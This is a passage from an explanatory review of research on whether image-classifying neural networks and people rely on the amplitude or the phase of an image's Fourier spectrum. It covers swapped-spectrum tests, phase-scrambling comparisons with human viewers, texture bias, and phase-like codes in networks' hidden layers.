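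Filling the gaps with 1 also makes the two kinds of damage hard to compare. In the idealised 32 × 32 image from the first section, the coarsest waves have an amplitude of about 56 and fine ones about 4, so setting the amplitude to 1 nearly removes a coarse wave but leaves a fine one with a quarter of its strength. Replacing a missing phase with 1, meaning one radian, can damage the amplitude too. The two members of a mirrored pair need opposite phases for the image to have real pixel values, but here they get the same phase. If the software then keeps only the real part of the result, as is common, the phase becomes zero and the amplitude shrinks to cos(1), or 54% of what it was.

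Other retraining experiments suggest that networks rely more on phase. Tan and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50 networks on swapped CIFAR-10 images, which combined the amplitude of one image with the phase of another, and tested them on intact images. When each swapped image was labelled with the class of its phase donor, the network reached 92.7% accuracy, close to the 94.1% of a network trained on intact images. Labelling by the amplitude donor gave 51.7%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing, so amplitude also carries some class information.

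Tan and colleagues also used both labels at once and got 92.3%. They infer that a network free to learn from either spectrum learns mainly from the phase, but a test on intact images can't show this, because both spectra of an intact image belong to the same class. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they gave a ResNet-18 one output for each donor's class. Accuracy rose as they put more weight on the phase donor's label, especially on corrupted images. These results help explain why swapped images with phase labels became a training method, covered in a later section. Like the grid, though, they only show what a network can learn from swapped images after training on them.

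### The two assumptions

Chen and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that a CNN tends to rely more on the amplitude spectrum than on the phase spectrum unless its training effectively restricts it. The second is that over-dependence on amplitude may cause both sensitivity to common corruptions and overconfidence about images that belong to none of the training classes.

Each failure has a corollary. The first is that, for at least one image, the network fails to classify the image robustly when its amplitudes change by a bounded amount. The second is that, for at least one pair of familiar and unfamiliar images, the network gives the familiar image's label with high confidence to a combination of the familiar amplitude and the unfamiliar phase. Both are existence statements, so one well-chosen picture is enough to confirm either. The assumptions are about what networks *tend* to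 do, so testing them requires measuring how often networks do it.

Chen and colleagues support the second assumption with t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that similar items end up close together. They plotted the high-frequency amplitudes of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with those of noisy copies, and the two groups separated even though the noise was invisible. When they plotted CIFAR-10 images with images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, the groups overlapped. They conclude that noise changes the information the network uses, while the network can mistake an unfamiliar object for a familiar one.

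There are no matching plots for phase, but phase would probably have changed too, since noise easily shifts the phases of weak, fine waves. In the idealised image, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would typically shift them by up to about 53°. For noise, Chen and colleagues' claim that common perturbations have little influence on phase is true only of the coarse waves.

The overlap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also casts some doubt on the first assumption. If different kinds of object have similar amplitude spectra, those spectra are of little use for telling the objects apart, and a network that relied on them would be unlikely to match the accuracy of CNNs. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because a t-SNE plot can hide differences that a network could use, but the same caution applies to the original argument.

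### Counting all three outcomes

A network can assign a swapped image to the class of the image that supplied the phase, the class of the image that supplied the amplitude, or some other class. If we only count how often it follows phase, a low score looks like reliance on amplitude even when the network is mostly choosing other classes. Kim, Kim and Lee counted all three outcomes for every possible pair in a set of test images in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022).

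They compared ResNet50, a standard CNN, with ViT-B, a vision transformer. Both were trained to recognise ImageNet's thousand classes. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other.

| Network | Phase-following rate | Amplitude-following rate | Neither | Phase as a share of answers that match a donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2.04% | 0.11% | 97.85% | 95% |
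| ViT-B | 33.92% | 0.26% | 65.82% | 99% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Its values are almost identical for the two networks, although one follows phase about 17 times as often as the other. ResNet50 follows phase 2% of the time and amplitude about 0.11% of the time, so most of its answers match neither donor image. Random guessing among a thousand classes would match the amplitude donor 0.1% of the time, so ResNet50's amplitude-following rate gives no sign that it identifies the class from amplitude.

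These rates are compatible with the revolver picture, because even a low rate leaves many images from which to choose a striking example. A thousand photographs make almost a million swapped images, and at a rate of 0.11%, a ResNet50 would assign about 1,100 of them to the amplitude donor.

"Relying on amplitude" can mean two things, and the table separates them. A network could take the class from the amplitude, as the revolver picture suggests, but ResNet50 hardly ever does. A network could also need roughly the right amplitudes to recognize an image from its phase. ResNet50 does fail when the amplitudes are wrong, and so does ViT-B about two times in three. This weaker kind of reliance is enough for much of what Chen and colleagues want to explain, because a corruption can cause an error by disturbing the network, without supplying another object's amplitude.

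Whether this fragility separates networks from people is less clear. The people Rhodes and colleagues tested with brief, masked pictures also did very badly when the amplitudes were wrong. And ImageNet networks usually haven't been trained on images covered in the hazy, misplaced detail that swapping produces, so their failure may have as much to do with unfamiliar clutter as with amplitude.

Kim and colleagues also multiplied all the amplitudes of an image, or all its phases, by a number that they lowered step by step from 1 to 0. Both networks were more sensitive to the reduction in phase, and ViT-B still reached 85.6% accuracy with amplitudes at a tenth of their original size. This is weaker evidence than the swaps, because multiplying every amplitude by the same number only makes the picture darker and lowers its contrast. The pattern of amplitudes, which might identify a class, stays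 the same. Shrinking the phases, however, moves every wave and destroys the picture. The experiment therefore shows that ViT-B copes well with dim images.

The difference between the two networks may come from their training rather than their design. ViT-B was trained first on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, and then on ImageNet's thousand classes, while ResNet50 was trained only on the latter. The rates also depend on the images and the number of classes, which is consistent with *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026), where swapping the spectra of raw pixels moved the prediction only about 14% of the time.

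### Do more accurate networks follow phase more often?

*The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (Garity, Fel and colleagues, 2024) tested over 150 networks on 5,000 ImageNet images with mixed phases. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images followed phase more often, and transformers generally did so more than CNNs. The best networks reached about half of human performance.

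If the trend is right, a low phase-following rate is a weakness of particular networks that better training or design can reduce, rather than a fixed property of machine vision. This affects how we read the results of Chen and colleagues, who tested networks that were small or old by 2024.

The paper is two pages plus references, and the conference programme lists it as a poster. Its biggest omission is the basis for the human figure. Garity and colleagues describe no participants, viewing times or scoring for people, and they don't attribute the number to an earlier experiment. The classic demonstrations they cite don't supply a figure either. Garity and colleagues may have assumed that people always recognise the phase donor, in which case "half of human performance" would mean that the best network followed phase on about half the images. I wouldn't treat the 50% as a measured gap until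 someone shows people the same 5,000 images under stated conditions.

Garity and colleagues define the score as the probability that a network gives a mixed image the same label as it gives the original, so it covers only one of the three outcomes. They report no amplitude-following rate, so we can't tell whether weaker networks gave the amplitude image's label or one that matched neither image. The rates for ResNet50 and ViT-B suggest that most of them matched neither.

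Garity and colleagues also report that more accurate networks rely on lower frequencies, which they connect with the use of phase. Their evidence comes from heatmaps that mark which pixels mattered to a prediction. They took the Fourier transform of each heatmap, calculated the share of energy at each frequency, and averaged the frequencies weighted by those shares:

$$\Lambda=\sum_{\omega}\omega\,\frac{E(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}E(\omega')}.$$

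A low Λ means that the heatmap is smooth, which does not necessarily mean that the network uses low frequencies in the photograph. For example, if a network recognised a dog by its fur, its heatmap could cover the whole dog evenly and so be smooth, even though the network relied on fine detail. The swap results are more direct evidence about phase than Λ is.

### Amplitude reliance and texture bias

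Geirhos and colleagues popularised a similar claim in 2019, that CNNs trained on ImageNet recognise objects by texture while people recognise them by shape. Chen and colleagues suggest that over-dependence on amplitude explains texture bias, and Tan and colleagues relate texture to amplitude and shape to phase. The two ideas overlap, but a network can be biased towards texture without following amplitude.

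Geirhos and colleagues tested networks with "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They didn't swap spectra. They used neural style transfer, which adjusts an image until certain statistics inside a trained network match those of the texture picture. The usual statistics form a Gram matrix. If Fᵢ(p) is the output of filter i at position p, each entry measures how strongly two filters respond in the same places:

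$$G_{ij}=\sum_{p}F_i(p)\,F_j(p).$$

Suppose first that the network had no nonlinear steps. Every filter would then just multiply each wave's coefficient by a fixed number, say Kᵢ(u, v), and (ignoring borders) the Gram matrix would be

$$G_{ij}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v}A(u,v)^2\,K_i(u,v)\,\overline{K_j(u,v)},$$

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate. The phases cancel, so in this simplified case the texture statistics depend on nothing but the amplitude spectrum. Real networks do have nonlinear steps, and after those steps the filters respond to how waves line up. Their Gram matrices therefore also record higher-order statistics, such as how often a short edge meets another at a corner. Two images can have identical amplitude spectra and very different textures in this sense. A brick wall and its phase-scrambled copy are an example.

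The amplitude spectrum includes properties that few people would call texture, such as whether a scene is mostly horizontal or mostly vertical.

A cue-conflict image therefore keeps much more of its texture donor than a swapped image keeps of its amplitude donor. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the supposed texture in cue-conflict images also contains colour, contours and parts of silhouettes. A network that recognises animals by small arrangements of edges would detect some of them in the stylised elephant skin and might answer "elephant". A swapped image loses the amplitude donor's edges, so the same network could have a strong texture bias on Geirhos and colleagues' test and an amplitude-following rate near zero. I think this is the most likely way to reconcile the two sets of results, but confirming it would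 require testing the same networks on both kinds of image.

Burgert and colleagues have other objections to the cue-conflict test. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more of the picture than the shape does. Human participants in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

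Their own experiment removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two in conflict. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories and asked 20 people to classify them after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them, using a 3 × 3 grid for global shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The figures below give accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

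| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP ViT, trained on images and text | 96% | 76% | 95% |

ResNet50 with basic training lost much more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from texture suppression, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on local shape. The shuffle also tests reliance on amplitude, because it leaves the inside of each square untouched, and they measured no change in the pictures' high-frequency energy. If the network had classified mainly by the strength of fine detail, it should have lost little accuracy, but it lost almost three quarters of it when structures no longer continued from one square to the next. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss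 could come from the artificial borders between squares.

The same architecture kept 62% after modern training, so reliance on local structure depends heavily on how a network is trained. It also depends on what the images show. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on satellite and aerial images, suppressing texture hurt performance substantially, which it hadn't done for photographs of everyday objects.

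In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues found that the standard measure of shape bias has the same flaw as a two-way score for swapped images. The measure is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

where nₛ and nₜ are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures therefore has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%.

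When CNNs could choose among all of ImageNet's classes, they averaged 4% for shape and 21% for texture on the cue-conflict images. About three quarters of their answers matched neither and were dropped, which gave a shape bias of 16%. When only the test's preselected classes counted, the same networks averaged 20% for shape and 30% for texture on the same images, a shape bias of 40%. CNNs matched texture more often than shape in both cases, but the size of the bias depends a great deal on the scoring rules.

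The images are also hard for people. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify the cues and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. They therefore built a new set of 6,000 pictures in which shape and texture appear separately. CNNs recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The shapes and textures come from different classes, so the 17-point difference isn't a clean measure of preference, but the results do show that these networks can make substantial use of shape when it is clear.

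The one direct link between the two literatures comes from Garity and colleagues, who found a significant relationship across their networks between following phase and shape bias on Geirhos and colleagues' images, though their text gives no correlation coefficient. We would expect some relationship, because recognising an outline despite misleading detail raises a network's score on both swapped images and cue-conflict images. But more accurate networks also followed phase more often, and if they also tend to have a stronger shape bias, the two scores would rise together even if neither influenced the other. Comparing networks of equal accuracy would help separate these explanations.

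## How do people and networks compare when phase or amplitude information is removed?

Standard convolutional networks lose accuracy sooner than people do as phases get noisier, the opposite of what we would expect if the networks recognised objects by amplitude. Some larger networks match or beat people on the same kinds of image, at least when people get only a fifth of a second to look. Even then, networks and people tend to fail on different images.

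In a swapped image, a second picture's amplitudes can lead a viewer to choose another class. Phase scrambling and amplitude equalisation add no second picture, so the loss of accuracy measures how much a viewer needs the missing information. The two kinds of test can give different results, because a viewer might ignore amplitude whenever phase is available and still classify fairly well from amplitude alone. A viewer that classified purely by amplitude would lose no accuracy under phase scrambling and fall to chance under amplitude equalisation, and one that classified purely by phase would show the reverse.

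### Sorting animals from vehicles

In *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021) tested people and networks on 576 colour photographs, half with animals and half with vehicles. They degraded each photograph in one of three ways. Low-pass filtering removed fine waves, high-pass filtering removed coarse waves, and phase scrambling mixed the photograph's phases with those of random noise. The noise had a weight of 40%, 60%, 65% or 70%, and each filter also had four levels.

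Fourteen people saw each photograph once, for 800 milliseconds, at a single type and level of degradation. Each person saw about 48 photographs for each of the 12 combinations of type and level. All 12 combinations degraded the photographs to some extent, so the mildest levels have to serve as the baseline.

The networks were AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, four CNNs with 8 to 201 layers. All were pretrained on ImageNet, and De Cesarei and colleagues fine-tuned them on 3,130 undegraded pictures of animals and vehicles. They repeated the fine-tuning ten times per network and tested the resulting networks at 15 levels of each degradation, including the four that people saw.

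They fitted a curve to each viewer's accuracy and took the threshold to be the level at which the curve crossed 80%. Guessing would give 50%. The filter cutoffs below are in cycles per image, assuming the published thresholds are base-2 logarithms, which fits the range of filters tested. The last column is the average correlation between the original and the scrambled picture at the threshold, assuming the scrambling averages the two phases as directions.

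| Viewer | Finest waves needed (low-pass) | Coarse waves that can go (high-pass) | Phase noise tolerated | Correlation with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | up to 11 | up to 65 | 58% | 0.38 |
| DenseNet-201 | up to 18 | up to 13 | 43% | 0.84 |
| ResNet-50 | up to 20 | up to 11 | 42% | 0.85 |
| VGG-16 | up to 21 | up to 14 | 37% | 0.91 |
| AlexNet | up to 35 | up to 11 | 34% | 0.93 |

People needed less of the picture than the networks did in every case. The human figure for phase agrees well with the experiment by Braun and colleagues, whose participants scored 75% at a correlation of about 0.41. The networks' scores dropped to 80% while the scrambled picture still closely resembled the original. The picture's amplitudes were almost intact at that point, apart from a final adjustment of brightness and contrast, so amplitude alone evidently wasn't enough for the networks.

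At the phase noise levels that both groups saw, all four networks were significantly less accurate than people at 40%, 60% and 65%. There was no reliable difference at 70%.

### Did they fail on the same pictures?

Two viewers who are both usually right will agree often, even if their mistakes are unrelated. De Cesarei and colleagues therefore divided the observed agreement by the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If people are right with probability p and a network with probability q, the expected agreement is

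$$pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

A ratio above 1 means that people and a network succeed and fail on the same pictures more often than expected by chance. The ratio was reliably above 1 for all four networks at the two heaviest levels of both phase scrambling and low-pass filtering. (The phase result is reported for the *least* degraded levels in one sentence of the paper's first discussion, but for the most degraded levels in the results and general discussion.) With high-pass filtering, there was significant disagreement at one level.

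De Cesarei and colleagues suggest that people and networks may draw on similar information in the scrambled pictures. A less interesting possibility is that both lean towards the same answer when they can't see much. Suppose a person and a network each answer "animal" for 80% of pictures, whatever the pictures contain. Each is right half the time, so the expected agreement is 50%. But they give the same answer 68% of the time, so the ratio of actual to expected agreement is 1.36.

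Such a shared bias is plausible here. The students in Loschky and Larson's study mostly called heavily scrambled scenes "natural", and in another experiment, described below, a ResNet favoured "dog" and "bird" for images with noisy phases. Agreement was above chance only at 65% and 70% noise, which are also far beyond the networks' thresholds. Separate agreement figures for animals and for vehicles would help show whether the bias exists.

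De Cesarei and colleagues used pilot tests on people to choose human levels that covered the steep part of the human curve, so the levels are less informative about networks than about people. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a more serious case. Ullman and colleagues had cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until most people could no longer name the object. The last reduction lowered recognition by 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision algorithms. When the crops were instead chosen based on a machine's failures, recognition dropped by a moderately large amount for a network and a small amount for people. The 80% thresholds are safer than the comparisons at shared levels, because the networks' curves used all 15 levels.

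### What happens when the amplitudes are flattened?

The largest gap in the table is for high-pass filtering. De Cesarei and colleagues suspected that the 1/f spectrum caused it. The eye and early visual pathway may compensate for this spectrum by boosting fine waves, a process called whitening. So the researchers whitened all the pictures used for the additional training and for testing, and ran the networks again.

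For high-pass pictures, the ResNet-50's threshold rose from 11 to 38 cycles per image, much closer to the human threshold of 65. Its performance on low-pass pictures got worse, with the threshold rising from 20 to 34. Its tolerance for phase noise fell only slightly, from 42% to 39%, and the other networks showed the same pattern.

Whitening is a useful control because it changes the amplitudes but keeps the phases. The networks' trouble with fine detail, but not with noisy phases, depended largely on the balance of amplitudes in their input. A simple correction to the amplitude spectrum therefore seems unlikely to fix their trouble with noisy phases.

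### A smaller gap with sixteen categories

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how people and three CNNs (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck. One of its twelve experiments altered the images' phase, and another equalised their amplitudes. The study predates the work of De Cesarei and colleagues, who knew of no earlier research that had altered phase to test how networks categorise images.

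In the phase-noise experiment, they scrambled greyscale photographs as Braun and colleagues had, raising the limit on the random angle from 0° to ±180° in steps of 30°. In the amplitude-equalisation experiment, they gave every photograph the average amplitude spectrum of the whole test set. Six people took part in each experiment and answered 1,120 trials, with 160 at each level of phase noise in the first experiment and 560 each for the original and equalised photographs in the second. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by 200 milliseconds of visual noise.

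People were slightly more accurate than the networks in both experiments. (The paper plots these accuracies without giving the numbers.) Their advantage was larger for added pixel noise, blur, high-pass filtering and rotation.

The amplitude-equalisation result slightly supports the idea that networks need the right amplitudes more than people do. But the networks did worse than people on nearly every distortion, and the gap was smaller for equalisation than for most. If dependence on amplitude were their main weakness, we would expect equalisation to produce one of the largest gaps. The phase-noise result doesn't fit the idea at all, since a network that classified by amplitude should have beaten people on that test.

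The networks also increasingly favored a few categories as the images got worse. For images with noisy phases, ResNet-152 chose "dog" or "bird" more and more often, while people continued to use the 16 categories about equally.

### Contrast, clutter, familiarity and viewing time

The gap for phase may have been so much wider in one experiment than in the other because the tasks, pictures, scrambling methods and viewing times all differed. De Cesarei and colleagues' participants had four times as long to look, with no noise afterwards to interrupt them.

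Geirhos and colleagues used a short exposure and a noise mask to make the comparison more even, because the brain has many connections that run back from later stages of vision to earlier ones and standard CNNs have none. The experiment therefore measures what people can do in a glance rather than their full ability. The mask may also have interfered more with scrambled pictures than with intact ones. It was 1/f noise, which looks roughly like a fully phase-scrambled photograph, so a partly scrambled picture may blend into it more easily.

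Lost contrast may also be a confound. Braun and colleagues had already found that it could not fully explain people's errors, and later data support this. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) left out of their scores every condition in which people averaged below 20% accuracy, where guessing would give 6.25%. People fell below 20% with phase noise of ±150°, which by the formula given earlier leaves the original at about 19% of its contrast, but stayed above it with plain photographs reduced to 5% contrast. People can therefore recognize much fainter pictures than the ones they failed on. Networks may be similar, since the ViT-B that Kim and colleagues tested remained accurate when they cut every amplitude to a tenth.

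Clutter is harder to rule out, as it was in the experiment by Braun and colleagues. The misplaced waves look much like independent noise with a 1/f spectrum, so a phase-scrambling test also tests tolerance for noise, and ordinary CNNs are known to handle noise poorly. A good control would fade the original by the same amount and add independent noise with the same average spectrum. If viewers did equally badly with these images, the result could be described either as a need for phase or as an inability to cope with noise.

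Scrambled images are also unlike anything in a standard training set. To test how much this mattered, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted images. The network trained on phase noise identified phase-noise images much better than people did, and networks trained on each of the other distortions also beat people on the distortion they were trained on. The scrambled images therefore still contained enough information to identify the objects, and a CNN could learn to use it. Ordinary networks scored poorly because of what they had learned rather than because of their architecture.

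This training did not give the networks a general tolerance for degraded images. Networks trained on eight distortions scored 11% to 14% on a type of pixel noise left out of their training, while a network trained on that noise scored over 70%. The human participants, moreover, were not trained on thousands of scrambled pictures. A network that beats people after training on phase noise therefore does not necessarily see as people do.

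### What larger models changed

In the 2021 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks and collected new human data, this time showing every participant the same images. Four people did the phase-noise experiment and four did the amplitude-equalisation experiment, again with 200 milliseconds per image. The best networks were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 test sets, including these two.

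The overall scores show what drove the improvement. They are averages over all 17 sets, which also include sketches, silhouettes and blurred images.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
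| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, so the 12-point difference comes from training. In a statistical analysis of all 52 networks, training set size had a strong effect on accuracy, and transformers had no overall advantage over CNNs after controlling for training data. Transformers and CNNs did differ in how much they gained from more data.

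Error consistency, in the last column, has the same purpose as De Cesarei and colleagues' agreement ratio. If two viewers are both right or both wrong on a fraction o of the images, and their accuracies alone predict a fraction e, then

$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e}.$$

A κ of 0 means that two viewers' errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. For example, two viewers who are each 60% accurate should both be right or both be wrong on 52% of images by chance. If this happens on 65% of images, κ is 0.27.

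Noisy Student, which learned partly from labels generated by another network, was by far the most accurate but was less consistent with people than the basic ResNet-50. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on five of the sets, such as sketches and blurred images, but not on the other 12, which include phase noise and amplitude equalisation. CLIP, which learned from photographs paired with text, came closest to people overall, but its score is also an average, so we can infer little about phase from it.

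Two papers from 2026 reanalysed these human data. In *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) used the pattern of confusions between categories to estimate how abruptly each person's or network's performance breaks down when less information gets through. CLIP's accuracy was not reliably different from people's, but its performance broke down more abruptly. Vision transformers as a group broke down no more abruptly than people on one of the study's two measures. The analysis pools phase scrambling with 11 other kinds of distortion, so it can't show whether phase contributes to the difference.

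Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped the distortions by how hard people found them. Vision-language models such as CLIP were the most consistently similar to people across moderate and severe difficulty. The abstract ranks CNNs as more similar to people than vision transformers at moderate difficulty and less similar at severe difficulty, but the introduction reverses this order, so the comparison should be treated with caution.

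Xu and colleagues also report that people stop agreeing with one another as phase scrambling becomes severe. A network can't be expected to match human errors that differ from person to person. Low error consistency on heavily scrambled images is therefore weak evidence that a network processes images differently from people, and comparisons at moderate levels of scrambling are more informative.

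People no longer always outperform networks on unfamiliar images. *LAION-C* (2025) tested people and recent networks on artificial distortions that were probably absent from the networks' training data. The best networks matched people on images broken up into mosaics, and did far better than the best person on images partly covered by stickers. None of the distortions it describes isolates phase, but the result suggests that unfamiliarity alone hinders the best current models less than it hindered the CNNs of 2018.

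### The amplitude and phase of an outline

In the conference abstract *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024) applied the same idea to animal silhouettes, altering the Fourier components of the outline rather than those of an image.

To describe an outline in this way, one can walk around it in N equal steps and record the position at each step as a complex number, x(n) + iy(n). The transform is then

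$$z_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\,[x(n)+i\,y(n)]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}.$$

Components with small k (positive or negative) describe the overall shape, such as a long body, and those with large k describe small bumps such as ears. A component's amplitude is the size of its undulation, and its phase helps to determine where along the outline the undulation falls. The components don't describe texture or background. Sliding the silhouette across the frame changes only z₀ among the outline's components, but it shifts the phases of nearly all the waves in the image. "Amplitude" and "phase" therefore mean different things for outlines and images, so a result about outlines doesn't carry over to photographs.

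Baker and colleagues asked 68 people to sort the silhouettes into nine kinds of animal, and compared their performance with that of a ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and SWIN. In one version they deleted all components beyond a cutoff, which left a smooth blob. In another they kept the amplitudes of those components but randomised their phases, which put bumps of the right sizes in the wrong places on the outline. People did slightly worse with the misplaced bumps than with the smooth shapes, while the networks did significantly better.

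The networks may have scored lower on the smooth shapes only because the outlines looked unnatural. To test this, Baker and colleagues made a third version with random phases and typical amplitudes that gave no clue to the animal. All the networks scored higher on these than on the smooth shapes, so some of the benefit of the animal's own amplitudes came from more natural-looking outlines. But the two transformers still scored lower than they had with the animal's own amplitudes, so they must have been using the sizes of the bumps as some information about the animal, regardless of where the bumps were.

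The abstract reports no such difference for the ResNet-50. The transformers' result is the clearest sign in these experiments that networks use amplitude information that people don't, although Chen and colleagues' claim about photographs concerned CNNs.

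## Do trained networks carry class identity in phase internally?

In the hidden layers of at least four image classifiers, something resembling phase affects the predicted class far more than activation size does. Yıldırım found this in June 2026 by applying Oppenheim and Lim's swap to the hidden layers instead of the pixels. In ordinary networks, this "phase" is mostly the plus or minus sign of each activation. A network can classify by sign internally and still ignore the phase of the input image, so the experiment doesn't settle whether CNNs over-rely on input amplitude, as Chen and colleagues claim.

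### Moving the swap inside the network

Take photographs A and B from different classes and choose a layer. Run both through the network as far as that layer and record its activations, the numbers it passes on. Then split every activation h into a magnitude |h| and a phase φ(h), and combine A's magnitudes with B's phases:

$$\tilde h_A=|h_A|\,\phi(h_B).$$

This hybrid replaces A's own activations, and the remaining layers finish the computation. The network has followed the phase donor if it predicts B's class, and the magnitude donor if it predicts A's. Exchanging the roles of A and B gives a second hybrid from the same pair. The method is a form of activation patching, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as manipulating a network's activations to shed light on its decisions.

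Phase has three different meanings in the experiment, depending on the network and the layer:

- **Complex angle.** Some networks compute with complex numbers. Each activation belongs to one location and one channel (the output of one filter across the picture), and its phase is its angle.
- **Fourier phase over the feature map.** Each channel of an ordinary network is a grid of real numbers, which one can treat as a small grey picture. Yıldırım Fourier-transforms the grid, swaps the spectra as Oppenheim and Lim did, and transforms back.
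- **Sign.** A real number can only point up or down the number line, so its phase is its sign. If A's activations are (3, −2, 1, −4) and B's are (−1, 5, 2, −3), the hybrid is (−3, 2, 1, −4).

The Fourier version is closest to the original experiment, but the sign version also has some precedent. *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) treats changing the signs of an image's wavelet coefficients as scrambling its phase, and notes that this destroys the image's geometric structure. A wavelet is a short burst of waves, so the sign of its coefficient indicates whether a light or a dark stripe falls at that spot. Deep inside a network, a sign shows only whether a learned weighted sum is above or below zero, which may have nothing to do with position.

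### Four networks and their results

Yıldırım drew 2,488 pairs from the validation images of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each layer therefore gets 4,976 hybrids, two per pair, and a random guess would match a given donor's class 1% of the time.

PRISM2D and GFNet are small networks that mix information across the image with learned filters in the Fourier domain. PRISM2D uses complex numbers throughout most of its computation and GFNet uses real activations. Yıldırım trained both on ImageNet-100 with the same recipe. For ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Yıldırım used public weights trained on the full ImageNet and restricted the models' predictions to the same 100 classes.

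| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on intact images | Follows phase or sign donor | Version of phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | about 93% | 91% | sign |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | about 93% | 88% | sign, before rectification |
| PRISM2D | 7 million | about 78% | 76% | complex angle |
| GFNet | 7 million | about 78% | 75% | sign |

These last-layer rates are close to the highest one could expect, because replacing *all* of A's activations with B's would make the network predict B's class only as often as it classifies B correctly. GFNet also reached 72% with the Fourier version. The two small networks almost never predicted the magnitude donor's class.

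With the same swap on raw pixels, PRISM2D and GFNet followed the phase donor only about 14% of the time. Yıldırım concludes that the networks build their phase code themselves rather than taking it from the image. The text doesn't give how often they followed the amplitude donor, so it's unclear what happened in the other 86% of cases.

PRISM2D's 76% shows that it uses phase, which is the least surprising of the four results because the network was built around phase. It adapts a language model that Yıldırım and Yücedağ (2025), in *Language as a Wave Phenomenon*, designed to limit what magnitudes could encode and so encourage the use of phase. PRISM2D keeps that model's phase-preserving operations, such as a nonlinear step that changes a number's magnitude but not its angle. The results for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are better evidence of what ordinary training produces.

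The networks also differ in how early the swap takes effect. ViT-B/16 follows the sign donor from its first block onwards, and does so more often when the swap is made in deeper blocks. The early result shows that the signs retain enough information about B for the rest of the network to recognise it. Yıldırım describes this as committing to an identity code in the first block, but an early swap can succeed before the network has computed any class. Replacing all the activations in the first block would also produce B's class, because the later blocks would then be processing B.

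### Why ResNet-50 first looked like an exception

Swapping the signs of two images' activations between blocks of ResNet-50 had almost no effect, because each block ends with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves no minus signs to swap. Yıldırım then moved the swap to just before the ReLU. The network now predicted the class of the image that supplied the signs in up to 88% of cases when the swap was made in late blocks, though still not when it was made in earlier ones.

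In the four-number example, A is (3, 0, 1, 0) and B is (0, 5, 2, 0) after the ReLU. The second swap happens before the ReLU and produces the hybrid (−3, 2, 1, −4), which the ReLU turns into (0, 2, 1, 0). This result is switched on in the same places as B, but its values are A's magnitudes. The 2 comes from a −2 in A that the ReLU would normally have erased. So in ResNet-50 the transplanted "phase" amounts to a pattern of which units are on and which are off.

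ResNet-50 ends with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's grid with its average. In Fourier terms, this keeps the zero-frequency coefficient (the DC term) and discards the rest. Yıldırım swapped only that coefficient between images. The swap had no effect before the last few blocks, but immediately before pooling it made the network predict the donor's class 93% of the time. Swapping all the other coefficients instead produced the opposite pattern.

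The 93% follows from the architecture. After pooling, the layers receive the same input from a hybrid with B's zero-frequency terms as from B itself, so the network assigns the hybrid to B's class as often as it does the intact picture. The change with depth is more informative. The Fourier phase of the feature map carried the class in about 70% of cases near the second block, then lost influence as the zero-frequency term gained it. Class information apparently moves from the spatial arrangement of the features to the channel averages.

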